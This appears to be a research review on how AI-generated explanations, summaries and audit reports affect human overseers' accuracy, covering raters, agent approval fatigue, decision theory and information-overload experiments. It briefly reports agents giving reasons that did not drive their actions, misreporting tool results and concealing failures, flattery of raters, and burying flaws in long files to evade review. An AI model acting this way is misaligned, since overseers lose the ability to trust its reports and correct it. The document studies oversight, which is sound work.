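# How AI-generated explanations and audit material affect the judgement of human overseers

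## What human overseers are asked to judge, and the material they are given

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means monitoring what AI systems produce or do and intervening when something looks wrong. Developers use it to train and test their models, businesses use it to keep control of automated work, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The overseer is the person who must accept, reject, correct or rate the system's output or actions, or decide whether anyone may use the system. Overseers now work with more and more material written by AI or about it, such as explanations, summaries, transcripts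 and test reports.

In September 2025 the Guardian described the working conditions of people who rate answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, in an article that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater started with 30 minutes per task, but about six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. Google replied, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that such ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If the answer also came with a model-written explanation of why it was right, she could spend her time reading the explanation or looking for an independent source. An explanation that exposed the step where the answer went wrong would let her catch an error she would have missed, but one that repeated the error fluently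 might lead her to accept an answer she would otherwise have rejected. The question is which happens more often, and under what conditions.

### Four kinds of decision

Rating outputs is an overseer's most repetitive task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* a cycle in which a model does a task, human judges state which result they prefer, and developers turn those judgements into training signals. The model therefore learns any mistake that raters make consistently. Fortune (2023) reported that a trainer working on Google's earlier chatbot compared two answers on the same news topic for helpfulness and relevance, and that workers often had to say whether an answer contained verifiable evidence. Raters can also judge each step of a model's reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) calls this process supervision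 and contrasts it with outcome supervision, where feedback concerns only the final result. Raters do not always know the subject they are judging. Android Authority relayed a report that the contractor GlobalLogic had told Gemini reviewers to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying they lacked expertise.

Overseers may instead be asked to approve an AI agent's actions. The agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a payment system, and pauses for permission at some steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person who grants permission is usually also the user, who has their own goal to pursue. At each prompt, the user has to assess the step as an expert would, foresee its side effects and remember its place in the plan.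 After enough prompts, users stop looking closely at what they approve, which practitioners call approval fatigue. Some of the actions, such as deleting a file or sending money, are hard to undo.

In principle, overseers who check finished work have more time. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient. They distinguish this from systemic oversight, in which a developer watches aggregate behaviour over days or weeks for signs of decline, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. UK AISI notes that an auditor's attention drifts when reading agent transcripts for sabotage, because nearly everything in them is fine.

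The last decision overseers are asked to make is whether to release a model at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a future in which AI agents do much of the safety research and people judge the resulting assessment. An over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake, even if no agent set out to deceive. The paper adds that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that are this hard to supervise. An employer can check a rater, who makes thousands of judgements, by scoring a sample against known answers, but a release committee makes only a handful of decisions and may discover an error only through the harm it causes. Findings about raters therefore apply only partly to committees.

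### The material and its authors

| Material | Who produces it | What it should add |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Usually the system under judgement | Reasons why the output is right, or an account of how the system reached it |
| Reasoning trace | A language model, before its answer | Intermediate text in which a false step may show |
| Summary | The same model or another | A short account of a long output or a long run of actions |
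| Quoted evidence | Outside authors; a model or search tool selects it | Passages for checking a claim |
| Critique | A second model, or a human reviewer | Faults the overseer might miss |
| Log | Recording software | A record of actions, tool calls and results |
| Audit report | Internal or external evaluators | Findings from tests of the system |
| System card | The developer | A published description of a model's tests, risks and safeguards |
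| Safety case | Usually the developer | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use |

Audit material is the general name for whatever helps someone judge a system: the last four rows, along with transcripts and raw test results.

Most of these texts have an author with something to establish, and in the first three rows that author is often the system whose reliability is in doubt. A reasoning trace may not accurately record how the system reached its answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, misreported what a tool had returned, or wrote reports that concealed a failure, and they recommend checking summaries against raw action logs. The logs are more reliable, but they are long, and few people can read them as fast as an agent writes them.

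Someone still has to compare quoted evidence with the claim, even though it looks safer because its words come from an outside source. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes a task in which raters, who sometimes had three minutes, received an answer together with AI-generated target sentences and their sources. Google's instructions warned that answers might misrepresent the evidence or go beyond it.

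UK AISI expects a safety case for alignment to combine theoretical guarantees with tests of a model's behaviour and internal workings. The reader has to judge each piece of evidence and then judge how far the pieces together support the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues regard the second step as a weak point because results can be correlated. Ten reassuring tests that share a blind spot are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. System cards have grown long, and anyone trying to reach a verdict from one faces a similar problem.

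The usefulness of material depends largely on how much it reduces the time and effort an overseer needs to check an output without trusting its author. A quotation with a page number makes checking easier, while a longer argument from the same model may not.

### Measuring an overseer's judgement

Let p be the share of outputs on which the AI is right. Let q1 be the overseer's accuracy where the AI is right, and q0 her accuracy where it is wrong. When her task is to accept or reject, q1 is the share of good outputs she accepts and q0 the share of AI errors she catches. Her overall accuracy is

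p·q1 + (1 − p)·q0.

In a hypothetical example, an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

| | q1 | q0 | Overall accuracy | Good answers rejected | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 78.0% | 180 | 40 |
| With explanation | 92% | 30% | 85.8% | 72 | 70 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 0 | 100 |

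For the same person on the same task, the explanation raises overall accuracy by almost eight points but halves the share of errors caught. A study that reported only overall accuracy would make the explanation look successful. An overseer who does nothing gets the best score in the table.

With p at 0.9, right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones, so one point gained on q1 offsets up to nine points lost on q0. If the AI were right only 60 per cent of the time and the explanation shifted q1 and q0 exactly as before, the same overseer's overall accuracy would fall from 72 to 67.2 per cent. The explanation lowers overall accuracy whenever p is below about 0.71. A result on overall accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI was right, and as AI systems improve, a loss in error-catching becomes easier to miss in the total. In the table, the explanation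 leads the overseer to accept 108 more good answers and 30 more errors, which makes things worse overall if accepting an error does more than 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good answer. That is probably not true of calculating a restaurant tip, but it surely is true of an agent with access to a bank account.

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and its rate is 1 − q0. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a right one, and its rate is 1 − q1. Neither rate alone measures discrimination, which is how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones, because both rates also depend on how readily she accepts outputs. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates discrimination from readiness to accept. It assumes that each output gives the overseer some impression of soundness and that she accepts the output when this impression exceeds a threshold. Discrimination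 is the distance between the typical impressions that right and wrong outputs make. In the simplest version of the model it equals z(q1) − z(1 − q0), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. In the table it drops from 1.09 to 0.88. If the explanation had only lowered her threshold, the overseer would still catch about 38 per cent of errors at a q1 of 92 per cent. Most of the decline in errors caught therefore comes from her greater readiness to accept outputs, and the rest from weaker discrimination. A warning or a change of incentives might correct her readiness to accept, but improving discrimination requires better evidence.

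Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output stand in for one's own checking, is one cause of over-reliance. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition from earlier research, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A person who checks diligently can still accept a wrong answer because she lacks the knowledge to see the flaw. The paper also mentions two causes of under-reliance: too little trust in the system and too much confidence in oneself.

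Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no settled way of measuring appropriate reliance. They warn that people who simply comply with an accurate system will score well without having judged anything. The usual count of over-reliance also treats overseers who abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice the same as those who had already made the same error themselves, although only the first group lost a correct decision to the AI. Twenty of the 22 studies used a sequential procedure to tell the two apart, usually recording a first judgement before showing the advice. Real overseers seldom work that way, because they see the agent's proposal first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing to a view beforehand as a protection against anchoring on the machine's answer, so the experiments may understate over-reliance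 in ordinary use. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices as participants.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. It is useful, but it does not guarantee discrimination. An overseer who says "90 per cent likely to be right" about every answer in the example is perfectly calibrated but catches no errors. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires human and AI together to judge more accurately than the better of the two alone. An overseer who accepts or rejects answers beats blind acceptance only if the errors she catches outnumber the good answers she rejects. In the table, she catches 60 errors and rejects 180 good answers without the explanation, and catches 30 and rejects 72 with it, so she does worse than blind acceptance in both cases.

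### Whether, how much, and in what form

Discussions of transparency often fail to separate whether an overseer should get material at all, how much of it, and in what form. An experiment that compares a bare answer with the same answer plus a 400-word explanation varies all three at once. If accuracy falls, the reason might be that explanations persuade overseers even when the answer is wrong, that reading 400 words left no time for checking, or that flowing prose hid a gap that a list of sources would have exposed. The remedy would be to withhold the explanation in the first case, shorten it in the second, and rewrite it in the third.

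The amount of material matters because the overseer's time is fixed. At about 240 words a minute, the Gemini rater needs about two minutes to read a 500-word answer, which leaves her 13 minutes for checking. If she also reads a 2,000-word reasoning trace, she has fewer than five minutes left. Information load is the amount of material a person must process for one decision in the time available, and overload is the point past which more material makes the decision worse. Where that point lies has to be measured. Load also depends on the form of the material. A summary reduces it if it replaces a log, but adds to it if the overseer must still read the log.

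### Attention as a bottleneck

UK AISI has made the limits of the overseer a research subject in their own right. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, observe that human judgement enters at every stage of making a model behave as people want: curating data, expressing preferences, auditing the system, and watching over it while it works. AI systems meanwhile produce ever more behaviour to monitor, much of it beyond unaided human expertise. They name five bottlenecks on the human side:

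- people's judgements are biased and shift with the context
- their values differ, and they dispute them
- their attention is limited, and so is their throughput, the number of judgements they can deliver
- they can reason only so far about what would have happened otherwise
- they cannot reliably verify work that exceeds their own expertise

This is an argument for a research programme, and its premise is that the human side of supervision remains under-examined. But its list shows a tension between two of the bottlenecks. Explanations, critiques and audit reports exist mainly to relieve the last one, by telling overseers what they could not work out for themselves, but they draw on the third to do so. The same tension appears in the analysis by Sterz and colleagues, whose conditions for effective oversight include epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, and self-control,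 which includes the ability to keep one's attention on the task. The material can give overseers the knowledge they need but also exhaust their attention.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes low throughput, where a fixed budget yields too few judgements, from high latency, where judgements arrive too late, for instance leaving an agent idle until it gets approval. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) formalises the throughput limit by treating human feedback as a communication channel of finite capacity, and gives upper and lower bounds on how well a model trained through it can perform. Once the useful signal fills the channel, further training fits the model to the channel's quirks, and the paper interprets flattery of raters as one result. The channel's capacity in practice has not yet been measured.

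Developers can respond by helping the overseer or by relying on her judgement in fewer cases. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call the first approach rater assistance, in which an AI supports the person making the judgement. The second is routing, which they call hybridisation. The human and the AI judge separately, and a rule decides whose verdict counts in each case, for example by comparing their confidence. Assistance gives the overseer more material to consider, whereas routing saves her attention for the cases where it should matter most. UK AISI lists as open questions whether raters tend to ignore AI assistance or follow it uncritically, and whether giving raters more time to reflect still improves a model when they produce fewer judgements as a result.

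## Theory: when more information should improve a decision and when it should not

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who maximises expected utility has no reason to refuse free evidence before making a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a related argument in 1931.

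Suppose an overseer can choose among acts a, such as accepting or rejecting an output, and considers several hypotheses h, such as that the output is right or wrong. She gives each hypothesis a probability P(h), and act a is worth u(a,h) to her if h is true. She can also run a free test with possible results e. Good's inequality is

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h)·P(e|h)·u(a,h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ P(h)·u(a,h).

The right side is her expected value if she picks the single act that looks best given what she already believes. The left side is her expected value if she waits for the result and then picks the best act given it, averaged over all the results she might get. Waiting cannot lower her expected value, because she can still pick the same act whatever the result, and it raises that value only if some result would change her choice.

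Suppose an overseer reviews answers from an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. Accepting a right answer is worth 1, accepting a wrong one −5, and rejecting any answer 0. Accepting everything is then worth an average of 0.4 per answer. A free test that flags 60 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones raises this to 0.61, because the overseer now rejects whatever the test flags. If the test flags only 15 per cent of wrong answers and still 10 per cent of right ones, a flag should make her more doubtful, but accepting the answer still has a higher expected value than rejecting it, so the test adds nothing. It does harm only if she misjudges it, for example by rejecting every flagged answer, which would lower the average to 0.385.

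Good's theorem concerns whether to look at a piece of evidence, while a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell compares two sources of evidence. Blackwell uses "experiment" for any process that turns the true state of the world into a signal, usually with some randomness. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if everyone who maximises expected utility would prefer A, whatever decision they face. As Kosenko (2021) states the theorem, this holds exactly when B is a garbling of A, meaning that B = ΓA for some matrix of probabilities Γ. Anyone holding A's signal could then produce B's by scrambling it. An answer with an explanation is therefore at least as informative as the answer alone, since the reader can ignore the explanation. A summary that a model writes from a log alone is never more informative than the log.

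Many pairs of documents cannot be compared in this way, and which of them is better depends on the decision. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that the two kinds of error are enough to make the comparison when there are only two possible states, such as right and wrong. For an overseer, one set of material is at least as good as another for every decision if it lets her catch at least as many AI errors (q0) at every rate of accepting good answers (q1).

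Good's proof covers facts learned for certain, and Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to uncertain evidence, such as an ambiguous test result. The theorem may fail, however, when beliefs are vague. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, it does not carry over, under plausible decision rules, to people with imprecise probabilities, such as an overseer who can say only that the risk of a hidden fault lies between 1 and 20 per cent.

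For audit material, the weak points are more practical. Good also counted consulting one's own records as an observation, and recommended it "provided that the cost is negligible". Long files violate this condition because they take time to read. The reader must also know P(e|h), which means knowing how likely she would be to see this material if the system were sound and how likely if it were not. This is hard to know when whoever wrote the file has a stake in the outcome.

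### Reading uses up attention

In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, the economist Herbert Simon (1971) argued that the cost of information falls mainly on the people who receive it. For example, he counted the time spent reading the *New York Times* as part of what it cost its readers. He also argued that a computer or department that processes information for others reduces the demand on their attention only if it takes in more of the information they used to receive than it puts out (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). By this rule, adding an explanation to an answer demands more of the overseer's attention unless it saves her some other work.

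The loss from a longer file is easy to calculate in a simple case. A reviewer has time to read 200 pages. One page of the file contains a flaw, which she has a 0.8 probability of noticing if she reads that page.

| File | Chance of reading the flawed page | Chance of catching the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 200 pages, all read | 100% | 80% |
| 1,000 pages, 200 read at random | 20% | 16% |
| 1,000 pages, with an index that puts the flawed page among those she reads nine times in ten | 90% | 72% |
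| 1,000 pages, with an index whose author hides the flaw | 0% | 0% |

If the longer file contains everything in the shorter one, an ideal reader, who can recognise surplus material and ignore it, could decide at least as well with the longer file. The reviewer does worse because she cannot tell which 800 pages to skip without reading them.

The short file does so well here because whoever chose its pages included the flawed one. If they would have left it out half the time, the reviewer's chance of catching the flaw with the short file is 40 per cent, which is better than sampling the full file at random but worse than using the good index. Adding reviewers also helps, but how much depends on how they share the work. Five who divide the 1,000 pages bring the chance back to 80 per cent, while five who each pick 200 pages at random reach about 58 per cent, because they read some pages more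 than once and others not at all.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies the same limit to a whole institution. If V is the number of items it must review in a period, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' available time, proper review requires V × L ≤ C. When the load, V × L, exceeds C, reviewers skip items or read them less thoroughly, and they miss more errors. The institution sees only the errors its reviewers catch, so it may get no warning of the decline. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, hiring enough reviewers to double capacity once postpones the breaking point by only 2.6 years. Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and using it requires measuring L, which nobody has yet done for most kinds of review.

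*Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models limited attention as a communication channel of finite capacity through which a decision maker receives information about the world. *The Alignment Bottleneck* later applied this model to human feedback. In the version given in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025), the decision maker chooses how often to take each act a in each state x to maximise her expected utility, subject to I(a;x) ≤ C, where C is the channel's capacity. The mutual information I(a;x) measures how much an observer could learn about the state from her act, so it is zero for an overseer who accepts everything.

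Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review a version in which attention has a price λ per unit instead of a fixed limit. The best she can do is then to take act a in state x with probability

P(a|x) = P(a)·e^(u(a,x)/λ) ÷ Σ_b P(b)·e^(u(b,x)/λ),

where P(a) is how often she takes that act overall and b runs over all the acts open to her. Her general habit of accepting thus enters her decision on each case. If attention is expensive enough, or her prior belief strong enough, she considers only one act.

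The formula implies that an overseer may accept about as many errors from a more accurate AI as from a less accurate one, because she checks the more accurate one less. Suppose a correct verdict is worth s more to her than an incorrect one, whether she wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects an answer. She then stops checking once the odds that the AI is right reach e^(s/λ). If that threshold is 20 to 1, she catches 55 per cent of the AI's errors when it is right 90 per cent of the time, 5 per cent when it is right 95 per cent of the time, and none when it is right more than about 95.2 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, she accepts about 45 errors from the 90 per cent AI and 47 from the 95 per cent AI, although the second makes half as many. The number of accepted errors falls only when accuracy rises beyond the point at which she stops checking.

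This overseer is acting rationally, given what she values. Her employer or the public may value a caught error far more than she does. To change her behaviour, they would have to make errors matter more to her or make the material easier to process.

The model assumes, implausibly, that people know which distinctions deserve attention before they have paid any. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) notes that applying the theory requires hard-to-verify assumptions about what people can find out. It also warns that treating information people acquired as if it had been given to them leads to overestimating its benefit. An experiment that reports accuracy without reading time risks the same overestimate.

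### Checking takes effort

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. Its main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, the overseer must trust it, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can confirm the answer by checking that the path crosses no walls, though a faulty path would not prove that the maze has no way through. NP-complete problems are similar, in that finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is fast.

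A drawn path is useful even if its author is careless or dishonest, because a reader can check it and see whether it is false. Most explanations in the research literature can't be checked this way. For example, a program that detects fake reviews may highlight the words that most influenced its verdict, but from these the reader learns more about the program than about whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld conclude that whether an explanation faithfully reports the model's reasoning matters little for a single decision. They rightly exclude model audits from this argument, because auditors often want to know how a system reaches its answers.

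Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments to support their theory. Explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the human and the AI together outperformed either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the team also did better when people saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is impressive, but deciding what counts as verification takes judgement, and Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results had been reported, so a prediction made in advance would be a harder test.

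They also treat verifiability as a matter of degree that depends on the person, the task and the explanation. A passage from a trusted source lets most readers check a simple fact. A proof may let a mathematician check a claim but be no help to anyone else. At the time of the decision, no explanation can let an overseer verify a forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

Whether an overseer should check an answer also depends on how long the check takes. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, a check finds four errors out of five, and each accepted error takes an hour to repair. A check then saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average. If it takes ten minutes, she should skip it, but a page reference that cuts it to three minutes makes it worthwhile. Experimenters have used mazes to test whether people respond to such trade-offs. An explanation can also lead her to skip a worthwhile check.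 If fluent prose convinces her that only one answer in twenty is wrong, she will expect a check to save only 2.4 minutes and skip even the three-minute one, although the real error rate has not changed.

When an explanation is an argument, it gets harder to check as it gets longer. If an argument has a thousand steps and one of them is false, there may be no short way to check it. Researchers who study AI debate call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

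### The author chooses what to show

According to the classic economic theory of disclosure, readers have some protection against an author with something to sell. Sanford Grossman and, independently, Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who can withhold information about quality but cannot lie about it. Suppose a developer has a safety score between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and wants readers to think its system is as safe as possible. If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume a score of 5, so developers with higher scores would publish them. The silent ones would then average 2.5, so those above 2.5 would publish too. This continues until readers take silence to mean the worst score, and hiding a result no longer helps anyone.

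The same suspicion applies to favourable evidence. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman with a chart on which one particular furnace has a lower lifetime cost. A wary buyer should wonder what was on the charts the salesman chose not to show.

For this to work, readers must know that the seller has the information. If half of all developers never ran the test, a silent developer might simply have no score to publish. In the example above, developers who do have a score then publish it only if it exceeds about 4.1, and readers who reason perfectly assume a score of 4.1 for every silent developer, even one whose system scored 1. A published list of the tests that every developer must run would stop low scorers from hiding this way, because readers would know that a silent developer has a score, even though the list itself contains no results.

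Readers must also notice what is missing. A reviewer who reads 200 of 1,000 pages cannot treat a missing result as a bad sign, because it may be on a page she did not read. An author who has to disclose a damaging fact can therefore disclose it and still hide it from her, by putting it in a document too long for her to finish.

Economists have modelled this kind of deliberate overload. A seller must disclose a relevant fact about his product to a buyer who can look closely at only a few topics, so he surrounds it with irrelevant facts. As extra messages become cheaper, he sends more of them, the buyer becomes less likely to pick out the one that matters, and she buys a product she would have refused had she understood it. A language model can write such padding very cheaply. In the example of the 200-page reviewer, a 4,000-page file cuts the reviewer's chance of catching the flaw to 4 per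 cent, and a 16,000-page file cuts it to 1 per cent.

The seller's strategy depends on what the buyer does by default. He gains by burying problems if she will buy unless she finds one, and by guiding her to his strongest evidence if she will refuse unless persuaded. Similarly, a developer should gain from making a file obscure when the overseer approves anything in which they find no fault. If the overseer instead refuses until convinced, the developer at least has a reason to make the favourable evidence easy to find. Requiring plain language does not fully solve the problem in these models, because the seller can respond by making the product itself more complicated.

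Overload can happen without bad intentions. In a related model, many sellers compete for one buyer's attention. As messages become easier to send, she first gains from the wider choice, then loses as weak offers multiply, and eventually stops screening them. A company could likewise overload the readers of a safety report if its legal, security and research teams each added a chapter in good faith. A reader's main defence is time. Simon recalled his father's rule, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", and observed that people often notice the flaw in a fast talker's argument only the next day.

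### Ten reports may carry little more weight than one

Short, honest and readable reports can still mislead someone who counts them, because the strengths of separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied only when the pieces are independent. Suppose safe systems pass every test. Of the unsafe systems, 10 per cent have a fault that no test can detect, and each test independently misses the faults of the others 30 per cent of the time. An overseer initially considers a system equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

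| Tests passed | Probability that the system is safe | What she believes if she treats the tests as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 91% | 99.995% |

After the first three passes, the next seven raise the probability that the system is safe by about two percentage points. That probability cannot rise above 91 per cent, however many tests the system passes, because no test in the set can find the fault that remains in doubt. An overseer who treats the ten passes as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of almost 2,000. Only a different kind of test would help, and a single test that could detect the hidden fault would be more useful than any number of repetitions. This arithmetic underlies Bowkis and colleagues' concern about safety assessments that AI agents produce.

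Similarly, adding raters makes an average rating more precise only up to a limit if their errors are positively correlated. If n raters make errors of the same typical size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten raters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two.

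An answer and its explanation are correlated when the same model writes both. Suppose the model can produce a convincing explanation for 99 per cent of its right answers and 95 per cent of its wrong ones. Reading a convincing explanation should then raise an overseer's confidence that the answer is right from 90 per cent to 90.4. If she treats the explanation like the opinion of an independent expert who would endorse only a third of the wrong answers, her confidence rises to 96 per cent. The weight an explanation deserves depends on how much harder it is for the model to write a convincing one for a wrong answer than for a right one, which an overseer seldom knows.

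### What experiments should find

Experiments can test these arguments, and some possible results would count against them.

- If attention is the constraint, accuracy should rise with the amount of material, level off and then fall. The fall should come later for people with more time or a good index. If accuracy falls even among people who had ample time to read everything, the likelier cause is that the material persuaded or confused them.
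- Explanations that overseers can check should help them catch more AI errors without making them reject more good answers. Explanations that only argue for the answer should increase acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.
- Overseers should catch a smaller share of errors as the AI becomes more accurate, and higher stakes should restore some of their checking.
- When an author knows where the faults are and wants approval, a selection of pages by that author should expose fewer of them than a random sample of the same length.
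- Additional reports based on the same tests should raise confidence more than accuracy. A report based on a different method should do more for accuracy, even if it is the only one.

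## Laboratory studies of how the amount of information affects judgement

Most experiments on the amount of information are older than language models. Psychologists and consumer researchers gave people more or fewer facts about a patient, a horse race or a brand of detergent, then recorded how well they judged and often how confident they felt. The facts were usually true, and nobody had written them to persuade the participants, so these experiments show how the amount of information affects judgement when persuasion plays little part.

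### Confidence rises faster than accuracy

The classic experiment is Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). Its 32 judges, who ranged from undergraduates to practising clinical psychologists, read the case file of a fairly normal young man in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality and said how confident they were.

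*Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) described a similar experiment with eight experienced horse-race handicappers. According to *Do You Really Need More Information?* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999), a chapter of a CIA book on analysis, each handicapper picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables he would most like to have from a list of 88, which included the jockey's record. He then predicted the first five finishers in each of 40 past races, once with each set of variables, from smallest to largest.

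*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three further studies. In one, as described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), college football experts predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams. They started with six measures of each team's performance and received six more at a time, up to 30.

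The table compares the judges' first and last answers. The handicappers' percentages are for picking the winner and come from *Additional information*, on Jason Collins's blog.

| Experiment | Information | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp | One to four parts of a case file | 26% → 28% | 33% → 53% |
| Slovic | 5 to 40 variables per horse | 17% → 17% | 19% → over 30% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 6 to 30 measures per team | 63% → 67% | 68% → 79% |

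By the end of Oskamp's study, the judges expected to be right almost twice as often as they were. The handicappers were well calibrated with five variables but badly overconfident with 40.

The flat accuracy is less surprising given that the handicappers received the variables they valued most first, so the later ones had less to add. Individual results also varied: two handicappers improved with more information, three got worse and three stayed about the same. With only eight people predicting 40 races, the experiment could have missed a real gain of three or four percentage points. Oskamp used a single case, and blind guessing would have scored 20 per cent, so his file may have contained few of the answers. The rise in confidence is better established, because it appeared in all three experiments and in every handicapper.

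Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time, and he reports that their two rankings of the same race differed more when they had more variables (passage reproduced in Big Al, 2020, *Study of Horse Handicappers*). This may help explain why having more variables did not improve accuracy. Each new variable adds information about the race, but the judge may weight it wrongly, or differently the next time. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people fail to allow for this when they say how sure they are.

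An overseer's statement that a longer report made her more certain is therefore no evidence that it improved her decision. Even among experienced professionals, confidence is not a good substitute for testing accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) found only a weak positive relation between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy.

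In one set of experiments, extra information made people less accurate. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked participants to predict basketball games from each team's win record and the half-time score. Half of them also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made fans more confident but less accurate, partly because they gave the statistics less weight and backed familiar teams instead. Fans who knew the names also earned less when they bet real money. Overload can't explain this, since two names take a second to read. A well-known developer's name on a test report might likewise lead overseers to give the test results less weight, though the study did not test this.

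The Center for the Study of Intelligence points out that additional information can lower confidence if it is contradictory. Temple Law's *Of Course Half the Information Is Enough* describes an experiment in which some participants read only the arguments for merging two schools, others read only the arguments for keeping them separate, and a control group read both. Participants who read only one side were more confident in their decisions than the control group. Confidence may therefore depend more on how well the facts agree than on how many there are. If so, an explanation that only supports the answer should make an overseer more confident than one of the same length that includes objections.

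People also make up their minds sooner than they expect to. In seven studies with more than 2,000 participants, *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) compared estimates of how much evidence people would look at with how much they used when the evidence arrived piece by piece. The estimates were too high because people started forming an opinion with the first piece. An overseer who asks for ten test reports may decide after reading the third. If so, the order of the reports matters more than their number.

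### The inverted U

Overload means that additional material makes decisions worse, which is a stronger claim than saying it leaves accuracy unchanged. Researchers usually trace the idea to *Human Information Processing* (1967) by Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert. They argued that as people receive more information, they use more of it in their decisions up to a point, then use less. Graphed, this forms an upside-down U.

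Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles on information overload from marketing, organisation science, accounting and information systems, and published a revised version in 2004. They describe the curve as controversial "but finally confirmed", and write that performance falls rapidly beyond the peak. However, they use the curve for two different things. In the definition they trace to Schroder and colleagues, the amount of information people use declines, whereas in their own diagram the accuracy of the decision declines. These don't always decline together, because someone who uses fewer facts can still decide well if she leaves out the unimportant ones.

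The number of articles is also weaker support than it seems. Eppler and Mengis searched for terms such as "information overload" and "cognitive load", kept articles in which overload was a main subject, and did not pool the results into an average effect. Their review is a good summary of how researchers have defined overload and what they think causes it, but it can't be used to estimate how large the decline is or how often it occurs.

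The best-known experiments supporting the curve concern shopping. Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn asked students to choose among brands of detergent, varying the number of brands and the number of facts about each. They scored a choice as correct if the brand was closest to the student's stated ideal. More information made the students more satisfied and more certain, but in the researchers' analysis it made their choices worse. Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974), in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, repeated the experiment with 192 housewives, who chose among 4 to 16 brands, and reached broadly the same conclusion.

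Critics soon disputed the scoring. *More Information Is Better* (Russo, 1974) argues that a longer list of brands makes the best one harder to find by luck. A shopper who picks blindly is right 25 per cent of the time with 4 brands and about 6 per cent of the time with 16. Suppose real shoppers find the best brand 40 per cent of the time with 4 brands and 25 per cent with 16. Their score falls, but they go from 1.6 times as good as chance to four times as good. An overseer deciding on one output also has no extra brands to compare, so her situation resembles only the part of the experiment that increased the number of facts about each brand, where the evidence for harm was weaker.

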